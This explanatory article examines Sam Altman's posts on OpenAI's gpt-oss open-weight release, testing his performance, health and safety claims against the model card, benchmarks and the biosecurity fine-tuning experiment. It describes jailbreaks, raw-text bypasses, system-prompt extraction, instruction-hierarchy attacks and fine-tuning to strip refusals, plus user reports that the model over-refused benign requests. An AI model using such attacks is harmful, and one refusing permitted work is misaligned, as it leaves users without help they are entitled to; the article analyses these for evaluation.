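# Sam Altman's August 2025 Posts on the Release of OpenAI's gpt-oss Models

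## What Altman posted on 5 August 2025, and what led to it

gpt-oss is a pair of language models that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, about 21 billion. Anyone can download both free of charge, run them on their own hardware and alter them, which OpenAI had not allowed with a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced the release on the social network X. He made large claims for the models there: they rivalled products that OpenAI charged for, the company had worked hard on the gravest safety problems, and the world could now build on American AI "based on democratic values".

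### What an open-weight release is

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers through training, in which the model repeatedly predicts text and a program adjusts each number slightly to improve the predictions. Anyone with the file and some fairly standard software can run the model. OpenAI normally keeps the file on servers it controls, so ChatGPT customers send questions and get answers without having access to the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file.

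That is still not fully open source. In Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*, Benjamin Lee, a professor of engineering and computer science at the University of Pennsylvania, explained that users can use an open-weight model unchanged or adjust its weights for a particular job, but that an open-source model includes more than weights. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI kept secret the training data and methods behind its most advanced models.

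The step is also irreversible. If a hosted model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the company can retrain it, filter its inputs and outputs, block the people abusing it or switch it off. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's disk. The file for gpt-oss-120b takes up about 61 gibibytes and the one for gpt-oss-20b about 13, so either fits on a cheap portable drive. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose, which can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document published with the models, concedes that determined attackers could do this and that the company would have no way to add protections afterwards or revoke access. OpenAI therefore had to investigate the models' dangers before releasing them.

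### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

After GPT-2, OpenAI kept the weights of its main language models private. Sherwood News listed GPT-3, GPT-4 and the "o" series of reasoning models among those whose weights the company never shared. The first public sign of a change came in a question session on Reddit, where someone asked Altman about releasing weights. He answered that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here" and that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy. The software developer Simon Willison had copied the remark to his blog by 2 February 2025, though some outlets later dated it to March. Altman had added that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that the matter was not the company's highest priority at the time. People who quote the remark tend to omit these qualifications, which are missing from Goldman's article and from AFP's *OpenAI releases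 free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025).

Within two months the priority had risen. ASCII.jp (2025), a Japanese technology site, dates Altman's promise of an open language model to a post of 31 March, and says he repeated it at the TED conference and before a US Senate committee. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave commercial reasons, which Willison (2025) reproduced the next day. Lightcap said start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for specialised tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. Fortune (2025) quoted a political argument from Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, that "U.S.-led democratic AI" would need a balance of open and closed models to prevail over authoritarian Chinese AI. Lehane wrote that open models would spread democratic principles, while closed ones carried the safeguards that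 prevent misuse. His argument is awkward for a company about to publish weights, because open models give up the safeguards he credited to closed ones.

OpenAI then postponed the release twice. *OpenAI's open model is delayed* (Zeff, TechCrunch, 2025) reports that on 10 June Altman moved it from early summer to "later this summer" because the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing". On 11 July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again, this time for safety. In a post carried by Gizmodo (2025), he wrote that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", and that it did not know how long this would take. *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, making the same point.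 He wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model after releasing it.

Not everyone believed this. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of the second postponement, and some people online thought OpenAI feared the comparison. Another rumour was that engineers had found a serious technical fault at the last moment. Gizmodo found no confirmation of the Kimi theory, and the rumours are based on a coincidence of dates and on hearsay. The official reason is at least consistent with OpenAI's publication of results from an unusual set of safety tests when it released the models 25 days later.

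### The posts of 5 August

Altman began the day with a post promising a lot of new things over the next few days, with "something big-but-small today" and a big upgrade later in the week, as iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI Teases Big Reveal* (2025) recorded. The upgrade was GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model, which followed on Thursday. Blockchain.News' aggregator page *OpenAI Announces Upcoming AI Feature Rollouts and Major System Upgrade* (2025) shows the time 3:51:26 PM without a time zone. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and this post's number gives 15:51:26 Universal Time (8:51 a.m. in San Francisco), so the aggregator's time is accurate to the second.

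The release came a little over an hour later. At 17:03 Universal Time, according to Blockchain.News' *gpt-oss Open Source AI Model Rivals o4-mini* (2025), Altman posted a short, excited message that opened "gpt-oss is out!" He wrote that OpenAI had made an open model at the level of o4-mini that ran on a high-end laptop, and a smaller one that ran on a phone. (o4-mini was a closed model that OpenAI had released in April 2025. The Blockchain.News article confuses it with GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model.) The long post, which opens "gpt-oss is a big deal", followed at 17:07:34, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT-OSS* (2025).

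These look like separate posts rather than a thread. The aggregator logged them as two items four and a half minutes apart, and the copy of the long post embedded by Maginative (2025), a technology site, stands on its own. The teaser is casual and in lower case, whereas the long post has regular capitals, six paragraphs and "we" throughout. Some of the long post was probably a prepared company statement. Goldman's article, timestamped seven minutes before the long post, quotes from three of the post's paragraphs as Altman's words on the release. So it seems fair to hold OpenAI, and not just Altman, to what the long post contains.

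The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted Altman's post in full in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. In the post's first paragraph, Altman called gpt-oss a state-of-the-art open-weight reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. He said that its "real-world performance" was comparable to o4-mini's, that people could run it on their own computer (or, in the smaller size, on a phone), and that OpenAI believed it to be "the best and most usable open model in the world".

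Altman was roughly right about computers and optimistic about phones. According to the model card, the larger model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16. OpenAI reduced the memory needed partly by storing most of the weights at low precision, using 4.25 bits each. The design also helps. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b contains 128 sub-networks, called experts, and the model uses only four of them for each fragment of text, so about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters are active at any moment. Even so, 80 gigabytes is the memory of a data-centre chip, and only laptops with the most memory come near it. thezvi had hoped for a model small enough for a standard phone and was disappointed.

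In the second paragraph, Altman wrote that OpenAI was making "the result of billions of dollars of research" available to as many people as possible, and believed that far more good than bad would come of it. His one example was that gpt-oss-120b did about as well on challenging health issues as o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. The billions can only refer to the company's research as a whole, because training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which thezvi priced at between $4.2 million and $8.4 million at cloud rates. One good use also does little to show that the good will outweigh the bad, because Altman did not weigh any harms against it.

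In two sentences on safety, Altman wrote that OpenAI had worked hard "to mitigate the most serious safety issues, especially around biosecurity", and that the gpt-oss models performed comparably to the company's frontier models, its most capable ones, on internal safety benchmarks. The biosecurity worry was that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. He did not mention fine-tuning, or that nobody can take weights back once they are released, the fact that had delayed the release in July.

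### Individual empowerment and privacy

In the fourth paragraph, Altman wrote, "We believe in individual empowerment." He said most people would prefer a convenient service like ChatGPT, but they should be able to control and modify their own AI directly when they need to, and "the privacy benefits are obvious". The blog post *OpenAI releases new open models* (2025) contains the same wording from the same day.

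The privacy argument is a good one for people who run the model themselves. Anyone who uses a hosted model sends every question and attached document to the company that runs the servers. A downloaded model works offline and behind a firewall, as Wired pointed out in a passage reprinted by Human Progress. A clinic that may not share patient records with outsiders could therefore use gpt-oss but not ChatGPT. OpenAI made a similar point in the model card about medicine in poorer countries, where cost also matters. But the models were also available from the start through Amazon's cloud service, and customers who rent gpt-oss there send their data to Amazon instead of OpenAI, which may or may not be an improvement.

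Control is a harder case. Altman argued that people should be able to modify their AI because it is theirs, and someone who accepts this will not want OpenAI to decide which modifications are legitimate. OpenAI couldn't decide that anyway once it had released the weights. If a hospital can adapt the model to its own records, somebody else can remove its refusals, and no licence or setting can allow the first while preventing the second. The argument from empowerment therefore works only if the worst modification anyone could make is tolerable. That depends on how dangerous the model can become, which can't be worked out from the principle of empowerment.

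In the fifth paragraph, Altman said he expected new kinds of research and products, "a meaningful uptick in the rate of innovation in our field", and many more people able to do important work. He ended with OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas) benefits all of humanity. To that end, he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". A stack here is the layered software on which developers build their products. Lehane had made the same case in March and named China as the opponent.

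### Seven claims

Taken together, the post contains seven claims that one can hold against evidence. They are not all of a kind.

1. gpt-oss is comparable to o4-mini in real-world performance, and is the best open model in the world. This is factual, although "most usable" depends on the user, and benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about real-world work.
2. gpt-oss-120b is about as good as o3 on hard health questions. This is factual and narrow enough to check.
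3. The models are comparable to OpenAI's frontier models on internal safety benchmarks. This is factual too, but OpenAI wrote the benchmarks and ran them.
4. OpenAI worked hard to mitigate the worst safety issues, above all in biosecurity. This is a factual claim about effort. Altman stopped short of writing that the effort had succeeded, which is what most readers will want to know.
5. Far more good than bad will come of the release. This is a forecast, with no date and no measure attached.
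6. The world can now build on an open AI stack made in the United States and based on democratic values. Where OpenAI made the models is a fact. Calling them "based on democratic values" is a statement of value, and Altman did not explain what in a file of weights would make it true.
7. Research and innovation will pick up. This is another forecast, and a hard one to score, because the field was moving fast already.

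### The model card

Much of the evidence on the first four claims comes from the model card, a document in which developers describe how they built a model, how it scored on tests and what they did about its risks. OpenAI usually calls its own a system card. It said it changed the name because other people would build gpt-oss into many different systems and make their own decisions about keeping those systems safe. People who download gpt-oss don't get the protections OpenAI puts around its models in ChatGPT, and OpenAI warned in the card that developers and businesses would in some cases have to add their own safeguards to reach the same level of protection.

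OpenAI described the models' performance in three slightly different ways that day. Its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI releases new open models*, made the strongest claim, that gpt-oss-120b "matches or exceeds" o4-mini on competition coding, general problem solving and the use of software tools. Altman's "comparable" is a little more modest. According to the card, the larger model only "approaches" o4-mini's accuracy on the main tests and "nearly matches" o3 on health. The card's list of contributors includes Altman but doesn't describe his contribution.

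## Benchmark tests of the performance and safety claims

OpenAI and others had already tested much of what Altman claimed for gpt-oss using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini and with other open models, and measured how close it comes to o3 on health and how it does on OpenAI's own safety tests. Nearly all the scores date from August 2025 and reflect the field as it stood that month.

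### How the models work

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each of gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers, a small component called a router scores the experts for the current token, sends the token to the four with the highest scores and blends their outputs. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes the model fast because few of its parameters are active at a time, but all the experts have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones.

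The model fits on one processor because most of its parameters are stored at low precision. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the weights would take up about 234 gigabytes and need at least three 80-gigabyte processors. The experts account for more than 90% of the parameters, so storing them in the 4.25-bit format shrinks the file enough to leave some room on a single processor for the text the model is working on. OpenAI also ran the later stages of training in that format.

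Users can set how long the model reasons before it answers, and the setting greatly affects its scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 67.1% at low effort, 73.1% at medium and 80.1% at high. OpenAI's headline figures come from the high setting, which is slow. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller gpt-oss-20b generated more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem.

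### The comparison with o4-mini

The figures below are OpenAI's own, from its model card, chart data and *Open models* page. All are percentages except the HealthBench scores, which are out of 100. On PersonQA, lower is better.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 80.1 | 71.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 90.0 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
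| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 19.0 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 24.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics, with tools) | 97.9 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 16.8 | 6.7 | 23.4 | – |
| PersonQA, wrong answers | 49.1 | 53.2 | 36.1 | – |
| HealthBench | 57.6 | 42.5 | 50.1 | 59.8 |
| HealthBench Hard | 30.0 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 31.6 |

Altman's claim that the larger model is "comparable" to o4-mini is fair on reasoning. gpt-oss-120b trails o4-mini by 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and is slightly ahead on Humanity's Last Exam. But OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), overstates the results. It says gpt-oss-120b matched or exceeded o4-mini on MMLU and did better on AIME, although its own table has o4-mini three points ahead on MMLU and ahead in both years of AIME. The AIME scores hardly separate the models anyway, because they are so close to 100%, and gpt-oss-20b beat gpt-oss-120b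 on the 2025 competition.

The gap is wider on factual questions. SimpleQA consists of about four thousand short factual questions and PersonQA of questions about people, and OpenAI ran both without letting the models search the web. gpt-oss-120b answered fewer SimpleQA questions correctly than o4-mini did, and it gave wrong answers to almost half of the PersonQA questions, against 36.1% for o4-mini. o4-mini also seems to have declined to answer more often, since its right and wrong answers together cover 72% of the PersonQA questions, against 79% for gpt-oss-120b.

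OpenAI attributed the shortfall to size, since smaller models hold less knowledge, and pointed out that models make fewer such mistakes when they can look things up. But people who run the model offline for privacy, as Altman suggested, can't let it search the web and would have to supply their own reference documents.

### Outside tests and early reviews

Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025), published the day after the release, gave gpt-oss-120b 58 points and gpt-oss-20b 48 on the testing company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The larger model scored above o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, but below o4-mini and o3. This agrees with the model card's statement that gpt-oss-120b "approaches" o4-mini.

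Artificial Analysis's index does not support Altman's phrase "the best and most usable open model in the world". DeepSeek's R1 (59) and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B (64), both Chinese open-weight models, scored higher than gpt-oss-120b. Altman would have had a better case on efficiency. R1's file is more than ten times as large, and Artificial Analysis knew of no better model that ran on a single H100. gpt-oss-120b also used a quarter as many tokens as o4-mini to complete the index, and hosting companies charged a median of 15 cents per million input tokens, against $1.10 for o4-mini. So "most usable" is defensible for people with modest hardware or budgets, but "best" was wrong on this index. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese, far stronger than gpt-oss and some months behind the best closed models. In mid-2026 the US standards institute NIST rated one of them, GLM-5.2, about level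 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Individual reviewers' opinions varied more than the benchmark results did. In *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, Willison (2025) ran the smaller model on a Mac in under 12 gigabytes of memory. It wrote a playable Space Invaders game after 11 seconds of reasoning. He called this very competent for a model of its size, but preferred the version from GLM 4.5 Air, a Chinese model that took up 47 gigabytes. At high effort, the OpenAI model spent nearly six minutes on a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison thought OpenAI probably now had the best open models, and later added an update with a less favorable ranking from Artificial Analysis. He left open how well the models could use tools, such as search and other programs, over a long session.

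thezvi collected reactions from other users. A developer called Taelin found gpt-oss-120b smarter than Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen 3 in a first round of private tests. Many others were disappointed, and the commonest complaint was that the models knew remarkably little outside science, mathematics and programming. One commenter wrote that Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B, open models not much larger than gpt-oss-20b, got 10 to 12% on SimpleQA, against its 6.7%. If so, size can't be the whole explanation, and OpenAI's choice of training data probably matters too. Some users guessed that OpenAI had trained mostly on machine-written text to avoid copyright trouble, or had left out general knowledge to protect ChatGPT's sales. These were guesses, and OpenAI has kept the data secret.

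Exam questions are a poor guide to the "real-world performance" Altman wrote about. CORE-Bench Hard is a closer test, because it requires a model to reproduce the results of published research from the papers' code. The larger model gets 80% on PhD-level science questions, but Princeton's results page *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)* gives it only 11.1% on CORE-Bench Hard with one agent program and 8.9% with another.

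### Faulty hosting

Hosting companies probably caused some of the early disappointment. Few people own an 80-gigabyte processor, so most of those who tried gpt-oss-120b rented it from a host, often through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different hosts. Havard Ihle tested the models on his WeirdML benchmark, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. In his results, which thezvi reprinted, gpt-oss-120b scored 35.5% when OpenRouter picked the host (mostly Groq) and 40.2% when the requests went to Fireworks. The same change raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 30.0% to 35.9%, slightly above the larger model's score when OpenRouter picked the host.

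Every host was supposed to run the same weights, but the software around them differed. OpenAI had trained the models on a new message format called Harmony, which labels who wrote each message and keeps the model's reasoning separate from its answer. A host has to reproduce the format exactly, which was easy to get wrong. For instance, it has to delete the reasoning from earlier turns. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's post on Hugging Face, reported that even the template supplied with the official download departed from OpenAI's published format, mostly in how it handled tools.

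Artificial Analysis then tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, at different hosts on AIME 2025, at high effort and with 32 runs each. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores: 93.3% at six hosts, 86.7% at Groq, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure, and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of open models. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running old software that ignored the effort setting and treated every request as medium. This is consistent with the model card, which gives a score of 80.0% on this test at medium effort without tools. Azure customers who requested high effort had been getting the weaker medium setting without being told.

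By 20 August, Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3%, while Amazon had fallen to 80.0%. ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that Amazon fell 6.3 points short on GPQA Diamond, and that Amazon's scores later improved. OpenAI published a compatibility test so that hosts could check their set-ups. Because results varied by host, a bad review from the first fortnight is weak evidence about the models unless the reviewer named the host. Hosting doesn't explain the models' poor recall of facts, however, because OpenAI measured that itself.

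### Health

Altman's comparison with o3 on health came from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built. It contains 5,000 conversations in which members of the public or health professionals ask for help. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a new Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, checks each answer against the criteria. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations.

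OpenAI's chart data support Altman on both. gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6 on the full HealthBench test against 59.8 for o3, and 30.0 against 31.6 on the hard subset. It was well ahead of o4-mini, which scored 50.1 and 17.5. It compared less well on HealthBench Consensus, which contains only criteria that several physicians agreed on. There it scored about 90, slightly behind o3 (92.8), o4-mini (91.8) and even the older o1 and o3-mini.

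The claim is also true only of the larger model. gpt-oss-20b, which a clinic could run on an ordinary computer, scored 10.8 on the hard subset. Language may be another obstacle in the poorer countries where OpenAI hoped open models would help most. On a professionally translated version of MMLU, gpt-oss-120b trailed o4-mini by 2.8 points in French, 8.4 in Yoruba and 9.0 in Swahili.

HealthBench scores do not measure patient care. Language models wrote most of the test's conversations, and no patients take part. A high score shows that the answers contained what physicians wanted to see, but not whether a person would understand the advice, follow it or get better. A doctor can also examine the patient, read the records and follow up later. When OpenAI launched the test, it acknowledged that doctors do not usually write chat-style answers and that the test therefore does not reflect how clinical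 care works, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, adds that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to medical evidence, so it is unclear whether a "correct" answer matches what medical guidelines recommend. OpenAI also warned people not to use gpt-oss in place of a doctor, or to diagnose or treat illness.

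### The internal safety tests

OpenAI tested whether the models would produce disallowed content, such as hateful material or advice on committing crimes. Testers requested such content, and another language model judged whether each response was safe. On the older set of requests, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.967 and 1.000 depending on the category, about the same as o4-mini, but OpenAI said its recent models all do so well on this set that it is no longer useful for comparing them. The newer set is deliberately hard, with longer and less straightforward conversations that resemble real use. On this set, gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini in nine of the eleven categories, tied on extremism and scored lower on violent crime (0.817 against 0.845). The lowest score for gpt-oss-120b was 0.692, on non-violent crime, which means it gave an unsafe response in about three in ten of those conversations.

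These scores count only unsafe responses, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect 1.000. Users complained that gpt-oss refused too much. Sherveen Mashayekhi could not get it to identify the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise", and it proposed one wrong song after another. thezvi thought some excess refusal was inevitable, since a model that anyone can attack for as long as they like needs stricter defaults.

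OpenAI tested the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, by inserting known examples into harmful requests. gpt-oss-120b resisted between 97.9% and 99.3% of the time, and o4-mini between 97.4% and 99.1%. Known jailbreaks are easier to resist than new ones, and within days of the release a user claimed that the model complied nearly every time when sent raw text outside the normal chat format.

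The models did worse on tests of the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI trained them to put system instructions, which come from whoever runs the model, above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. In one test, the system message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make it say the words without meeting the condition. gpt-oss-120b resisted in 78.0% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. When users tried to extract the system message, gpt-oss-120b revealed it in about 17% of cases and o4-mini in under 1%. This matters more for an open model than for ChatGPT, because a small business that builds a chatbot on gpt-oss may have little protection apart from its system message. OpenAI acknowledged that system messages would be less effective at stopping jailbreaks than they are with o4-mini, and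 suggested that developers could fine-tune the models to be more robust.

The model card doesn't contain the comparison with "our frontier models" that Altman promised in his post. Its safety tables compare gpt-oss with o4-mini throughout and, for disallowed content only, with GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. The card's performance charts include o3, but the safety tables don't. Altman could accurately have said that gpt-oss was comparable to o4-mini on disallowed content and known jailbreaks.

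A September 2025 comparison by NIST's AI centre gives some outside support for the jailbreak result. It tested three DeepSeek models against gpt-oss and three other American models. Given publicly known jailbreaks, the American models complied with 5 to 12% of harmful requests and the DeepSeek models with 95 to 100%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The 5 to 12% range is for the American models as a group, so gpt-oss could be anywhere within it.

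All these safety scores are for the model as OpenAI released it. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, NIST noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well the model resists jailbreak prompts.

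## The biosecurity claim: the fine-tuning experiment and its outside review

Altman wrote that OpenAI had worked hard "to mitigate the most serious safety issues, especially around biosecurity". To reduce the danger, OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from the training data and trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. But much of the unusual work went into measuring the danger. OpenAI attacked its own model before release to see how much harm others could do with it. The published evidence suggests that the filtering and refusal training would do little to stop a determined attacker, so the case for the release depends almost entirely on the measurement.

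### The threshold for High capability

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's policy for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that OpenAI rates "High" in any of them needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. According to the definition quoted in the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High in biology if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The baseline for comparison is the tools available in 2021, roughly a search engine, rather than other chatbots.

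On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat ChatGPT agent, a web-browsing relative of o3, as High in biology and activate the matching safeguards. OpenAI could not attach such safeguards to downloaded weights, so a High rating would have made gpt-oss very hard to release under the framework, and OpenAI was deciding the rating itself.

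### Filtering and refusals

OpenAI used filters it had already used for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training text, because a model can't easily explain material it wasn't trained on. It also cut several biology datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper on the fine-tuning experiment.

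Filtering the biology data doesn't seem to have worked very well. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, which is about as good as gpt-oss at general science and mathematics. If the cut had mattered, gpt-oss should have fallen behind o4-mini in biology once OpenAI had trained both to stop refusing, but it didn't. Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because an attacker who put the missing biology back might not gain much. But they also listed restoring the filtered documents among the things that could make the model more dangerous than their tests showed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed the results in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*. He guessed that the filtering did very little, but put the chance of a big effect at 40%.

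Other research suggests that stricter filtering can work much better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), published the same month as gpt-oss, reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. This slowed their largest models' learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computing power, and filtering became more effective as models grew.

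Filtering does not fully solve the problem. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may still be able to recover abilities that filtering was meant to remove from specialised biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) ranks strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant method so far, but still describes the protection of open-weight models as an unsolved problem. OpenAI may have had a better mitigation available than the one it used, but it is hard to be sure because the company didn't publish how much text it removed. A commenter on Greenblatt's post complained about this omission.

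The refusals work as long as nobody alters the model. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about zero because it declined to answer. Wallace and colleagues then trained a version that almost never refused and performed about as well as the released model on general tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this vulnerability to retraining as a general weakness of open-weight models.

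### The simulated attacker

OpenAI's experiment assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. It also assumed that the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That last assumption is more about expertise than money, since by thezvi's estimate the computing for gpt-oss-120b also cost seven figures.

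OpenAI then altered the model as an attacker might. It took a nearly finished gpt-oss-120b, trained it to stop refusing requests, and trained it further to be as good as possible at biology with the help of a web browser. It made a separate version for cybersecurity and released neither. It did not make one for AI self-improvement, where it judged the model to be far from High. The experiment tested whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to High capability, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability.

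### The results in biology

Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins that cover ordinary laboratory work someone making a weapon would also have to do. The model card lists the altered model's results alongside the scores of human experts.

| Test | What it contains | Human scores | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions about errors in published lab procedures | median expert 42%, consensus 54% | below both |
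| TroubleshootingBench | errors in 52 lab procedures that are not online | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% | below |
| Tacit knowledge | multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% | between the two |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions about virology experiments | average 40% | above |

A consensus score is calculated by grading the experts' most common answer to each question, and it is usually higher than a single expert's score. The panels were small, with 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as the 80th-percentile score, whereas the card labels it the consensus score. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, because every model also scored below the expert median.

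So the altered model knew a great deal, but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI's "not High" verdict depends heavily on that weakness. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and one of the outside reviewers, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI had rated o3 below High. In the paper, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge and below it on the other tests, so if o3 was not High, gpt-oss probably wasn't either. But this reasoning relies heavily on ProtocolQA's 108 questions. A reviewer recommended removing ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly, and OpenAI refused, saying this would leave a major gap. The results on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added after the reviewers' advice, at least agree with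 the ProtocolQA result.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested the altered model on four of its own benchmarks. On average, the model performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also had people test the model by hand and give it longer design tasks. According to OpenAI's summary, the model was less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

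In cybersecurity, the altered model scored below o3 on professional hacking challenges, and no model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks unaided. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, one level above High.

### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what people can already do with available models. If people can already download an equally capable model for free, another one adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues relied on this comparison more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. The framework also allows this reasoning. Fortune (2025) reported that the April update left open the possibility of OpenAI releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a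 similar one.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and gave it a browser, but it tested the rival open models without fine-tuning and mostly without browsing. The comparison therefore understates what an attacker could do with the rivals and overstates how much risk gpt-oss added. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the marginal risk was small. It doesn't show that the total risk was small, and if anything suggests that the open models already in circulation were more dangerous than their scores indicated.

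OpenAI summarised the result less carefully. Wallace and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities", and that the altered version was in general the most capable open model they tested, with a statistically significant lead on TroubleshootingBench. In the introduction to the model card, OpenAI asked whether the release would significantly advance open models in biology and wrote, "We found that the answer is no." The word "significantly" makes that defensible, but readers who stop at the introduction will not learn about the possible small increase.

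The answer also depended on timing, and OpenAI's case would have been noticeably weaker if it had released the model in June. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with R1, and Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the process. SecureBio had finished its analysis by then, so OpenAI itself compared the newer models with the altered gpt-oss and found them competitive.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought OpenAI had chosen the right pair of tests, an absolute limit and a relative one, provided a bad result would really have stopped the release. He was less sure about the result, because one of the biology charts seemed to him to show a potentially substantial jump, and because gpt-oss is far cheaper to run than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had considered only test scores, not ease of use.

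His larger worry was that the process can repeat. If every developer may release a model slightly better than the best one available, ten releases that each add three points produce a thirty-point gain without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning and said developers should therefore also consider absolute risk. They thought that even small open models might one day reach High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology, including Luna, the cheapest. These are closed models with safeguards, but the best open models are only some months behind.

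### What the outside reviewers could see

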